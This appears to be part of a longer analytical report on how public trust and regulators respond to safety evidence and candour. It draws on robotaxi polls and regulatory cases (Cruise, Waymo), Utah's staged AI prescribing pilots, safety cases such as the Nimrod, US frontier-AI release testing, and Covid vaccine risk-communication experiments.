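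### Self-driving cars after 2018

The share of respondents afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% to 73% between two American Automobile Association (AAA) polls, one taken before the Tempe crash and one after. A year later the figure was 71%, Insurance Journal reported. A two-point drop could easily be chance in samples of about 1,000 people, so the rise seems to have lasted at least a year.

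It is less certain that the Tempe crash caused the rise. AAA had found 78% of people afraid in early 2017, so the 63% may have been unusually low, and some of the rise may have been a return to normal. A Tesla driver using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system also died in California five days after Herzberg, before AAA did its April interviews. Federal investigators had published nothing by the time of those interviews, so the strongest evidence about Uber was not yet public. If coverage of the crash did frighten people, they were reacting to the death and the video.

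AAA's polls are too far apart to show how people react in the first days after an accident, but daily brand tracking can. In April 2021, two men died in a Tesla in Texas, and early reports said nobody had been driving. The polling company YouGov compared Tesla's scores from the day before the story broke with its scores eight days later.

| What the score measures | Before | Eight days later |
|---|---|---|
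| Whether people had heard anything about Tesla | 20.0 | 29.4 |
| Whether what they had heard was good or bad | 9.8 | −2.6 |
| General impression of the brand | 14.2 | 8.8 |
| Whether they would be proud or embarrassed to work there | 18.6 | 17.9 |

The news reached many people and changed the score for what they had heard about Tesla by 12.4 points, but the score for their impression of the company changed by less than half as much. The score closest to a lasting judgement of the company barely changed. Eight days is too short a period to tell whether the impression recovered.

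The early reports were also wrong. Investigators later concluded that the owner had been at the wheel, drunk and speeding, and found no sign that Autopilot was on. The crash therefore provided almost no evidence against Autopilot, but the news coverage had already damaged Tesla's image. Developers can reduce such errors by releasing crash data quickly, if someone independent can check it.

### Blame for the same crash

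*Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* reports an experiment using six imaginary road accidents. Each accident had the same causes and consequences whether a person or an automated car was driving. In five of the six, participants blamed the automated car more than the human driver and trusted it less.

The sixth accident sharply reversed this pattern. A follow-up experiment traced the reversal to the belief that a human driver was more likely than an automated car to have foreseen the accident. For example, most drivers who see a ball roll into the road know that a child may follow. Someone who thinks only a human would recognize this warning will blame a human more for ignoring it. The researchers conclude that people do not always hold automated cars to a higher standard. They judge each driver by what they think humans and machines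 are good at, and those beliefs may be mistaken.

Other experiments have found a more general bias against machines. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* randomly assigned 317 people to read about a human or a machine driver in simple, novel or complex situations. Blame depended on how difficult the situation was, but people blamed automated cars more than human drivers regardless. In *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, which used dilemmas where a crash was unavoidable, people tended to find a human driver's actions more morally permissible than the same actions by an automated car, possibly because readers can easily imagine themselves driving with a split second to decide.

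It can be reasonable to lose more trust in an automated car than in a human driver after the same mistake, even when the car deserves no more blame. One person's failure to notice a cyclist doesn't make other drivers more likely to miss one, but when an automated car fails to notice a cyclist, every car with the same software may do the same. The accident is evidence about the whole fleet until the company finds and fixes the fault. This shared risk doesn't justify more blame, because blame concerns what the driver should have done on that occasion.

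Participants in these experiments read complete and accurate descriptions, which newspaper readers seldom get in the first days after a crash. The experiments also can't show how long the blame would last, or whether a hundred articles would have more effect than one.

### Waymo's reputation in 2026

YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Waymo's impression score among Americans fell during 2026 while the share who would consider using it rose faster. This suggests that trust and use are different things.

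National polls show a similar separation. YouGov put the same questions to about 1,100 Americans in each of its three *Driverless Cars* polls, in March 2025, September 2025 and May 2026.

| | March 2025 | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think a driverless car is safer to ride in than one driven by an average person | 6% | 7% | 7% |
| Think the average person's car is safer | 68% | 70% | 65% |
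| Expect widespread driverless cars to increase deaths and injuries | 34% | 42% | 34% |
| Support driverless taxis in their own city or town | 25% | 24% | 31% |
| Believe driverless taxis already operate there | 11% | 12% | 19% |

Support for local driverless taxis rose by six points between March 2025 and May 2026, slightly more than sampling error would usually produce. The share of people who considered driverless cars safer stayed at about one in fifteen. The share who expected the cars to cause more deaths and injuries was eight points higher in September 2025 but had returned to its March level by May 2026, and the temporary rise hardly affected support. Acceptance therefore grew without a clear increase in trust that the cars would avoid crashes.

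People who doubt that robotaxis are safe from crashes may still accept them because they feel safer from harassment or crime. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County in early 2026 (MyNewsLA, *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026). Only 9% considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey. But 23% considered them safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for services such as Uber and Lyft. Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%. A woman who travels alone at night could reasonably choose a robotaxi even if she thinks it is a little more likely to crash.

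Impression scores don't measure trust in safety. In YouGov's May poll, 59% named lost jobs for human drivers as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share that named technical malfunctions. Someone who thinks Waymo's cars are safe may still dislike the company for replacing taxi drivers. Waymo also had bad publicity about safety, including the recall over school buses in December 2025, and national scores can't separate the effects of job concerns from those of safety concerns.

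Consideration depends on whether Waymo is available. Suppose that 40% of people who believe driverless taxis operate in their area would consider Waymo, compared with 5% of everyone else. If the share who believe they have the service rises from 12% to 19%, as it did between September and May, consideration will rise from about 9% to nearly 12%, even if no one comes to like the cars more. Impression could fall at the same time among people who know Waymo only from the news.

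Kothari reports in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* that acceptance is higher where Waymo operates. People there may have grown used to the cars, but Waymo may also have chosen cities that were already friendly to it. Surveying the same residents before and after a launch, along with residents of a similar city without one, would help distinguish these explanations.

Only 5% of Americans said they had ridden in a driverless car by February 2026 (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). In a survey of Denver voters covered by Axios' *Poll* (2026), 58% had not ridden in a robotaxi and were unlikely to, while 32% were likely to try one. Willingness to ride can also depend on the weather. Among 1,002 adults in another YouGov poll, only 22% had at least a fair amount of trust in driverless taxis, but 29% would be comfortable in one in good weather.

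A company that treats growing ridership as proof of trust may therefore be surprised by the reaction to its next serious crash. Its regular passengers can weigh the news coverage against their own experience, but they are a small minority. Other people rely mainly on the news, and their votes affect how governments treat the company. In YouGov's May poll, 71% of Americans wanted more regulation of driverless cars and 6% wanted less.

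## What convinces regulators

Official documents from recent cases suggest that a specific failure, or a company's silence about one, influences regulators more than a good average safety record does. Few researchers have studied how regulators judge safety, so this section relies mostly on individual regulatory decisions.

### How a regulator's position differs

Unlike a member of the public, who can distrust a robotaxi for any reason, a regulator must act on grounds that the law recognises, and a company can sue if the regulator doesn't. The law also determines who has to prove what, so equally doubtful evidence can keep a drug off the market but leave a car on the road. In the United States, a drug company needs "substantial evidence" that a new medicine works before it may sell it, but a carmaker certifies its own vehicles. If a car later seems dangerous, the road safety regulator, NHTSA,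 has to show that it has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. An appeals court held in 1975 that a part is defective if it fails in a significant number of vehicles in normal use.

Regulators can also demand evidence that the public never sees. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for its internal analyses, including drafts, and for video of every incident in which one of its cars had passed a stopped school bus. A company that fails to answer fully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million. This makes "we know of no other incidents" stronger evidence in a reply to NHTSA than in a press release, because a false statement to the agency could cost the company far more.

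Regulators deal with the same companies for years, so they can compare companies' promises with their later results. If a company misleads them once, its later reports become less believable. But long relationships can make regulators too lenient, especially when they depend on the industry for technical knowledge or hope to work in it later.

Regulators also tend to get more blame for approving a harmful product than for delaying a good one. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. President Kennedy gave her a medal. If she had held up a safe sedative for a year, few people would have noticed. Similarly, the FAA's critics still bring up its approval of the 737 MAX and rarely mention safe aircraft that entered service late.

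Suppose that approving an unsafe system would do four times as much harm as delaying a safe one. A regulator who wanted to minimise harm would approve the system once the odds that it was unsafe fell below 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. If she would get 19 times as much blame for the first mistake as for the second, and wanted to minimise blame, she would wait until the probability fell below 5%. To get from 20% to 5%, the developer would have to supply further evidence that was about 4.75 times as likely if the system was safe as if it was unsafe. That evidence might take years to collect, and people who would have benefited from the system would go without it in the meantime.

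### What studies of regulators have found

The best evidence on regulators' behaviour comes from drug approval, where there are hundreds of decisions to compare. Daniel Carpenter (2002), in *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval*, found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease they treated got more news coverage and had wealthier patient organisations. Those groups draw attention to the harm caused by delay, which partly offsets the fact that regulators are usually blamed more for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one. Neither news coverage nor a patient group's wealth is evidence that a drug is safe, though both may be related to how urgently patients need it.

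Some drug approvals may depend on deadlines as well as evidence. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reported that drugs approved in the two months before a legal deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data.

Officials can also misread figures that conflict with their views. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) found that staff at the World Bank and Britain's international development department interpreted numbers less accurately when the numbers were about minimum wages than when they were about a skin cream. These officials worked on development, so the result may not apply to safety inspectors, but it suggests that professional training doesn't remove the influence of prior attitudes.

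For driverless cars and AI, the only evidence of what convinces regulators comes from individual cases. Official documents can show what a regulator knew and what reasons it gave, but not what it would have decided with different evidence.

### Cruise and the missing footage

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

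Officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, met Cruise the next day. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video they saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not tell them that the car had moved again. The DMV heard about the second movement from another agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. Eleven days later it suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test cars without a driver.

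The DMV gave two main reasons for the suspension: the cars might be unable to respond safely when a crash involved a pedestrian, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In a second order, the California DMV (2023) reasoned that Cruise's driverless test cars might have the same weakness, although the car in the crash was not one of them. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver aboard (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). A safety driver could have kept the car in the crash from moving off, so the DMV restricted the operations its evidence applied to.

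On 3 October the DMV knew that a Cruise car had run over a pedestrian, and it let the company keep operating. It suspended the permits only after learning that the car had dragged her and that Cruise had not disclosed this. It learned both facts at about the same time, so nobody can tell whether either alone would have led to the suspension. Neither order discusses Cruise's overall crash rate. Earlier warnings had less effect. San Francisco had asked another state regulator to impose safety requirements before letting driverless services expand, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The statement repeats the city's call to reverse the expansion.

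Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's findings. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with officials. Cruise's representatives had planned to play the whole video and let it "speak for itself", but in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Nobody described the dragging aloud. The firm found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and a fixation on correcting early reports that Cruise's car had caused the crash.

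Cruise's written report to NHTSA had to describe what happened before, during and after the crash, but it left out the dragging. A bad connection cannot explain that omission. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day, but did not correct the omission in a second report ten days after the crash. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of filing a false record to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). NHTSA had already fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reporting (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*).

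Cruise had handed over the footage, so the prosecutors' case did not depend on the company hiding the dragging completely. A company that knows the worst fact about an accident has to state it, not just supply a recording from which an official could work it out. This matters in practice because, according to the DMV's order, an omission delays the regulator's judgement of whether the cars are safe. Cruise's cars stayed on the road for three weeks after the crash.

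### Waymo and the school buses

Regulators investigated Waymo despite its low crash rate because its cars sometimes illegally passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off.

| Date | New evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | A news report of one car driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 20–24 November 2025 | Austin's school district lists 19 violations | NHTSA asks whether Waymo will recall its software |
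| 2–10 December 2025 | Waymo's internal review of the fault | Waymo recalls 3,067 vehicles |
| 23 January 2026 | Austin's count reaches 23, including violations after the recall | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opens its own investigation |
| 6 November 2026 | Most incidents in NHTSA's count date from after the software fix | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked |

NHTSA began with a single incident in which nobody was hurt. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and concluded that other such incidents had probably happened. High mileage makes a low crash rate more convincing, but here it counted against Waymo, because a fault that occurs once in a million miles would occur about twice a week in a fleet driving that much.

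The violations in Austin were hard to dispute because cameras on the buses had recorded them (Education Week, 2026). The school district did not depend on Waymo to find or report them. The district also said that five of the 19 violations happened after Waymo told it that new software had solved the problem, according to The Washington Times. Four days after the district's letter, Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defect investigations, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving while children travel to and from school, as the district wanted, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo agreed to the recall but not to suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

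NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of why its cars sometimes drove past stopped school buses. Waymo had designed the cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. After an update changed how the software predicted other vehicles' behaviour, it sometimes classified a car waiting for a stopped bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on. The cars had received 12 citations and caused no collisions. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still decided on a recall.

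By then Waymo had already updated every car, so the recall did not cause the fix. It did put on record Waymo's account of the fault and its claim that every car had the remedy by 17 November 2025. NHTSA could test that claim, because any similar incident after that date would be evidence against it.

The remedy could not have prevented one later incident. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January and queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. A comparison with the average driver would have made Waymo look no worse than the traffic around it, but the law requires every driver to stop.

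In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after Waymo's fix, but that doesn't show whether the fix reduced the rate of incidents, because the fault was widespread for only about two months beforehand. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 25 in the next eight, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by 69%. NHTSA had asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would allow a proper comparison. The public cannot make one because NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says its cars have received no citations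 since March. NHTSA's query is not a finding that the fix failed, but even if incidents had fallen by 69%, NHTSA would still want to know why the remaining ones happened.

Waymo was quicker than Cruise to disclose a crash. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, and the company told NHTSA the same day (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA still opened an investigation. Waymo kept operating, though its openness may have had little to do with that. Waymo reported that the child's injuries were minor, and NHTSA, unlike the DMV, does not issue operating permits.

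### Permission in stages

A regulator that cannot yet tell whether a system is safe can allow limited use and base its next decision on the results. Utah is doing this with AI that prescribes medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular state rules for one company, for up to 12 months at first, if the agency that normally enforces them agrees.

In October 2026, a pilot began in Utah in which an AI system from Nolla Health diagnoses acne and chooses a treatment from a short list of topical medicines. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the state's conditions, which loosen as the number of patients grows. The zero-failure bound gives the tightest limit on the error rate that a run without errors could establish at each stage.

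| Stage | Physician's check | Highest error rate left open if no errors are found | The same, if physicians miss half of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before it is issued | 3% | 6% |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews each decision afterwards | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| After that | Reviews a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

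*Limits are at 95% confidence and assume one prescription per patient.*

The bound also limits how much harm the next stage could do. If the AI is wrong 3% of the time, the 400 patients in the second stage will receive about 12 wrong prescriptions before a physician sees them. That may be tolerable when the worst likely outcome is a rash, but not when the drug can stop someone's heart.

The last column matters because a physician who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions in a row may barely read the next ten. Utah could measure this by slipping a few deliberately wrong prescriptions into the queue and counting how many the physician catches.

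Weekly samples are better at detecting common errors than rare ones. Suppose a software update causes errors in 2% of prescriptions and a physician reviews 20 a week. She has a 33% chance of seeing at least one error in the first week and a 96% chance within eight weeks. If the update causes an error in only one prescription in 1,000, her chance of seeing one in any given week is 2%. An update is therefore a good reason to return to full review for a while.

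Utah's earlier pilots also set numerical standards. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a system usually has to reach a stated rate of agreement with the clinicians who check it, and a system that misses the target does not advance. In one pilot the office describes, physicians must agree with over 98% of the first 250 decisions, then with over 99% of the next 1,000. A system could pass the first test with four disagreements and still have a long-run disagreement rate of about 3.6%. Some disagreements will be differences of opinion rather than errors, which is one reason not to require complete agreement.

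The state also corrected a weakness in its agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for nearly 200 medicines. At first, the system could move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, subject to the state's approval. That averages little more than one per medicine, so the system might have qualified without ever renewing some of the riskier ones. Now each group of medicines needs its own 250 prescriptions. The state has also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

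In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately, even though it was staged. They argued that every renewal needs clinical judgement, and complained that the board had learned of the pilot only after it went live. The state refused, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care.

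That reply was a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but it didn't show whether the AI should ever work with less supervision. Neither did the early results. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But a physician checked every decision, so few serious errors should have reached patients even if the AI was poor. The disagreements between the AI and the physicians were much better evidence, and Doctronic rated the ones it reported as minor-to-moderate risks at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system also found potential weaknesses that ordinary patients would be unlikely to reveal.

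The board now has a working group that reviews proposals before the state approves them. The state office says the board is well placed to notice where a pilot has too little supervision.

### Safety cases and the Nimrod

Staged permission works when the first mistakes will be small. An oil platform or a passenger aircraft can kill everyone aboard on its first day, so regulators need a reason to believe it is safe before it operates. Some ask the operator for a safety case.

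Britain extended this approach to offshore oil and gas after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended it, and since 1992 operators have needed the regulator to accept a safety case for each installation. Before that, inspectors checked whether a platform followed detailed rules. But the rules could not cover every hazard on every platform, and an operator could follow them all without understanding what might destroy its platform. To make a safety case, the operator has to identify the hazards and explain how it controls them, and the regulator can then challenge its reasoning.

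A poor safety case can be worse than none if people rely on it. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a very hot duct. All 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the Nimrod about two years earlier without identifying the danger.

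Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems had presented the work as complete, although it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Neither the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft nor QinetiQ, the company that was supposed to give independent advice, checked the work properly.

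Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. This belief turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. The document provided almost no evidence of safety (its likelihood ratio was close to 1) because its writers would have reached the same conclusion about a dangerous aircraft.

The Nimrod's flying record was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The Royal Air Force added air-to-air refuelling to the aircraft in 1982, after more than a decade of service, and the Review identified that change as one of the design flaws behind the fire. Flights before the change could not show whether the modified aircraft was safe, and later flights without refuelling were little more useful.

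Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. She wants engineers to look for ways it could be unsafe instead. Haddon-Cave similarly wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases". He also wanted them to be shorter and written by the people who run the system.

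The Nimrod case suggests that a regulator could test any safety case by asking what the developer changed as a result of writing it. A thorough search for hazards in a complex system should find some. If the developer found none and changed neither the design nor the operating limits, either the system was already excellent or the search wasn't thorough. A developer could make trivial changes just to pass this test, so the regulator would also have to judge whether the changes mattered.

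Britain's Ministry of Defence had both operated the Nimrod and, in effect, regulated it. In 2010 the ministry also created the Military Aviation Authority to oversee air safety separately from the people who run the aircraft.

### American decisions on frontier AI

No US law requires the developer of a powerful AI model to get permission before releasing it. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement.

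Events that month made the framework look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that these actions amount to a licensing system in practice.

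Companies can learn less from the Trump administration's AI testing framework than from California's treatment of Cruise. The DMV published the facts it relied on and the rules it applied, told Cruise how to seek reinstatement, and offered it a hearing. Other robotaxi companies could learn from the orders that they should describe everything a car did after a crash. By contrast, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reports that the administration would not disclose how its framework operates. Without that information, developers have to guess which test results would delay a release.

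Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of what a model can do might help someone misuse it. But the government could keep its test results private and still say which dangers it tests for, how serious a result must be to stop a release, and who decides. Bank customers similarly know what capital rules their bank must meet, although most of what its examiners find stays confidential.

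For the public, a model's release after government testing is evidence of safety only if the testers would probably have found a serious danger and stopped the release. If they lacked the time or expertise to do this, or had no agreed threshold for acting, the public could learn almost nothing from the release. The return of Anthropic's models after 19 days is just as hard to interpret without published reasons. The company might have made the models safer by fixing a fault, or the government might have decided that the unchanged models were less dangerous than it had feared.

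## What admitting risk and uncertainty does to trust

Officials who learn that a vaccine has a rare but serious side effect can disclose it, or they can stress the benefits and avoid mentioning it. In experiments, open statements about a Covid vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered their trust in the authorities. Most studies found that government pauses of two real vaccines in 2021 had only small or brief effects on willingness to get vaccinated.

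### The argument for reassurance

The case for playing risks down is short:

1. Telling people about a vaccine's drawbacks makes fewer of them accept it.
2. When fewer people accept a vaccine, more people die.
3. Officials should therefore play the drawbacks down.

In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen calls openness about side effects a real dilemma, because politicians who want to end a pandemic quickly have an incentive to tone down bad news. To justify doing so, they would need evidence that reassurance keeps acceptance higher than candour would, including after people hear about the drawbacks from someone else, and even then they might owe people the truth.

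### Whether candour puts people off

The largest experiments support the claim that candour lowers acceptance. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a vaccine. Vague versions called the vaccine "sufficiently effective" or its side effects "acceptable", while openly negative ones said, for example, that it was less safe or less effective than a flu vaccine (Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*). People who read about the drawbacks were less willing to be vaccinated, but open statements of neutral or favourable facts increased support.

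Part of that fall comes from what people learn, not from the candour itself. Someone who learns that a vaccine is worse than she assumed has a good reason to want it less. Petersen calls this hesitancy "reason-based" and argues that health authorities can still explain to her why vaccination may be worthwhile.

True but alarming news can also reduce acceptance on a large scale. In a study of vaccine posts on Facebook, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated that unflagged content encouraging scepticism had 46 times the impact of misinformation flagged by fact-checkers, according to Disabled World. The unflagged content included factual stories about rare deaths after vaccination. Such stories seldom mention how many people took the vaccine safely, so officials who stay silent leave readers without the number they need to judge the risk.

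Being open about risks had little effect when the facts were good. In January 2021, Kerr and colleagues randomly assigned 2,097 people in the UK to read one of four texts about Covid vaccines or nothing (*Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects*, 2021). The most detailed text listed a trial's results, including that about 90% of vaccinated younger adults had pain at the injection site. Its readers thought mild side effects were more common (27%, against 18% among people who read nothing), but they were no more worried and felt better informed.

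In that study, 84.4% of people who read the detailed text would accept a vaccine, compared with 86.9% of those who read nothing. With about 420 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of seven points to a rise of two. Willingness also did not differ when measured on a finer scale, so a large effect is unlikely. But the study could have missed a fall of two or three points, which would matter in a national campaign.

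### Whether lower acceptance costs lives

Suppose that for every million people who take a vaccine, it prevents 200 deaths and causes two. If admitting the risk leads 3% of a population of 10 million to refuse the vaccine, 300,000 people go unvaccinated and about 59 more people die. An official who expects this has a serious reason to choose her words carefully.

Whether refusals increase deaths depends on who refuses and what they do instead. In a young group for whom the same vaccine prevents one death per million and causes two, refusals would slightly reduce deaths. Someone who turns down one vaccine and takes another a week later loses little. Lower acceptance therefore increases deaths when the vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks for the people who decline it and they have no good alternative. People can't tell whether this applies to them without the information that reassurance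 leaves out.

### Whether reassurance works better

Petersen and colleagues found that vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and that it left people with less trust in health authorities and more belief in conspiracy theories than open communication did. Disclosing drawbacks raised trust but lowered acceptance. Stedtnitz and colleagues say that open statements of drawbacks reduced willingness barely more than vague ones did. Aarhus University states that vague communication lowers acceptance, but the abstract of the Petersen paper claims only that it does not raise acceptance.

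Kerr and colleagues' second study, with 2,217 people, tested clear rather than vague reassurance. A long text that praised the vaccines without any caution led readers to think the best one prevented 79% of cases, compared with 71% among people who read nothing. But no message, cautious or not, detectably changed willingness to be vaccinated. Many people had probably already made up their minds, since about 85% of those who read nothing would accept a vaccine.

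People may also fail to notice when a message leaves something out. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Wegwarth, Hertwig and colleagues asked 763 Germans who were hesitant about Covid vaccines to rank messages by trustworthiness. One message gave both benefits and harms as absolute risks, meaning how many people out of a given number are affected. Another gave only the benefit, as a relative risk. If a vaccine cuts cases from 20 in 1,000 people to one in 1,000, for example, the relative reduction is 95% and the absolute reduction is 1.9 percentage points. Both figures are correct, but the relative one sounds more impressive and doesn't show how common the disease is.

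In a survey by Wegwarth and colleagues, participants considered the one-sided message about as trustworthy as the complete one (p = 0.848), so the public does not automatically reward honesty with trust. In the same survey, 35% of participants said that public communication about Covid vaccines had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, while 12% said it had made them more open-minded. Of those who had become more sceptical, about 91% blamed communication they could not understand and 61% blamed missing information. People are not always right about why they changed their minds, and some may find it easier to blame confusing communication than to admit they were already suspicious.

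A British randomised trial from April 2021 had slightly more encouraging results. It compared messages written to persuade people to get vaccinated with versions rewritten to inform them about benefits, risks and the quality of the evidence. The balanced versions were just as trustworthy overall, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's summary, and slightly more so to people with neutral or negative views of the vaccine, whom a campaign most needs to reach.

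### When the bad news arrives later

These experiments all measured reactions to a message that nobody had yet contradicted. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens after a message is contradicted. In November 2020, the researchers asked 328 UK adults to imagine hearing a government representative announce a new Covid vaccine. Half, chosen at random, read a confident version, which said the vaccine was 60% effective and would allow restrictions to end. The rest read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" drive down infections. Everyone then read that the most reliable research put the figure nearer 40%.

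Before the bad news, the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated, so admitting uncertainty did not detectably lower either. The bad news reduced trust and willingness in both groups, but more in the group that had heard the confident announcement (d = 0.34 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.56). With a difference of this size, a random person from the confident-announcement group would lose more trust than a random person from the other group about 60% of the time. After the bad news, the confident-announcement group clearly trusted the representative less, but the difference in willingness could have been due to chance (p = 0.07).

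The cautious announcement was also wrong, because the true figure of 40% was outside its range of 50% to 70%. It may have damaged trust less because it also warned that there might be things "we don't know yet". Batteux and colleagues changed several parts of the wording at once, so we cannot tell from their experiment which part helped.

Stedtnitz and colleagues isolated the effect of giving a range in an experiment with 2,165 UK residents in December 2020. Within each group, participants read the same estimate of a vaccine's effectiveness or safety, but only some saw a range around it. They later read an updated estimate at the pessimistic end of that range. For safety, the estimate of serious side effects rose from two to six in 10,000.

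Adding a range did not reduce willingness to be vaccinated. One version, which explained that some side effects might appear only after the trials, lowered safety ratings by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. After the update on effectiveness, people who had seen a range were more willing to be vaccinated than those who had not. The pattern for safety was similar but could have been due to chance.

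People who had seen a range were also more likely to say the new figures were what they had expected, which supports the idea that ranges work by making bad news less surprising. But they mostly rated the vaccine no safer or more effective than people who had not seen a range did. If reducing surprise were the only way ranges protected willingness, those ratings should have been higher too.

Officials deciding whether to admit a drawback can compare the acceptance they would lose by admitting it with what they would lose if it were discovered. Suppose that admitting it now loses three percentage points of acceptance, and that hiding it loses ten points if it comes out and none otherwise. Hiding it then preserves more acceptance, on average, only if the chance of discovery is below 30%. Mass vaccination makes discovery likely. If a trial vaccinates 20,000 people and finds no cases of some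 side effect, the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 6,700, by the zero-failure bound. Among 100 million people, that could mean 15,000 cases, too many for doctors to miss. When Cruise kept silent about its car dragging a pedestrian, the regulator found out within weeks.

People might still discover a hidden risk only after the epidemic is over, in which case hiding it could save lives this year but damage trust in the next vaccine. Petersen argues that openness is worth its immediate drawbacks because health authorities will need trust for later vaccinations and crises. That is plausible, but participants in the experiments by Batteux and Stedtnitz received the bad news within a single survey, so nobody knows how much of the advantage would last for years. After the 2009 swine flu pandemic, critics accused health authorities of being secretive about how they made decisions and what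 evidence they used. *The swine flu vaccine, public attitudes, and researcher interpretations*, a review of qualitative studies, argues that more openness about uncertainty might have increased trust.

### Why the experiments disagree

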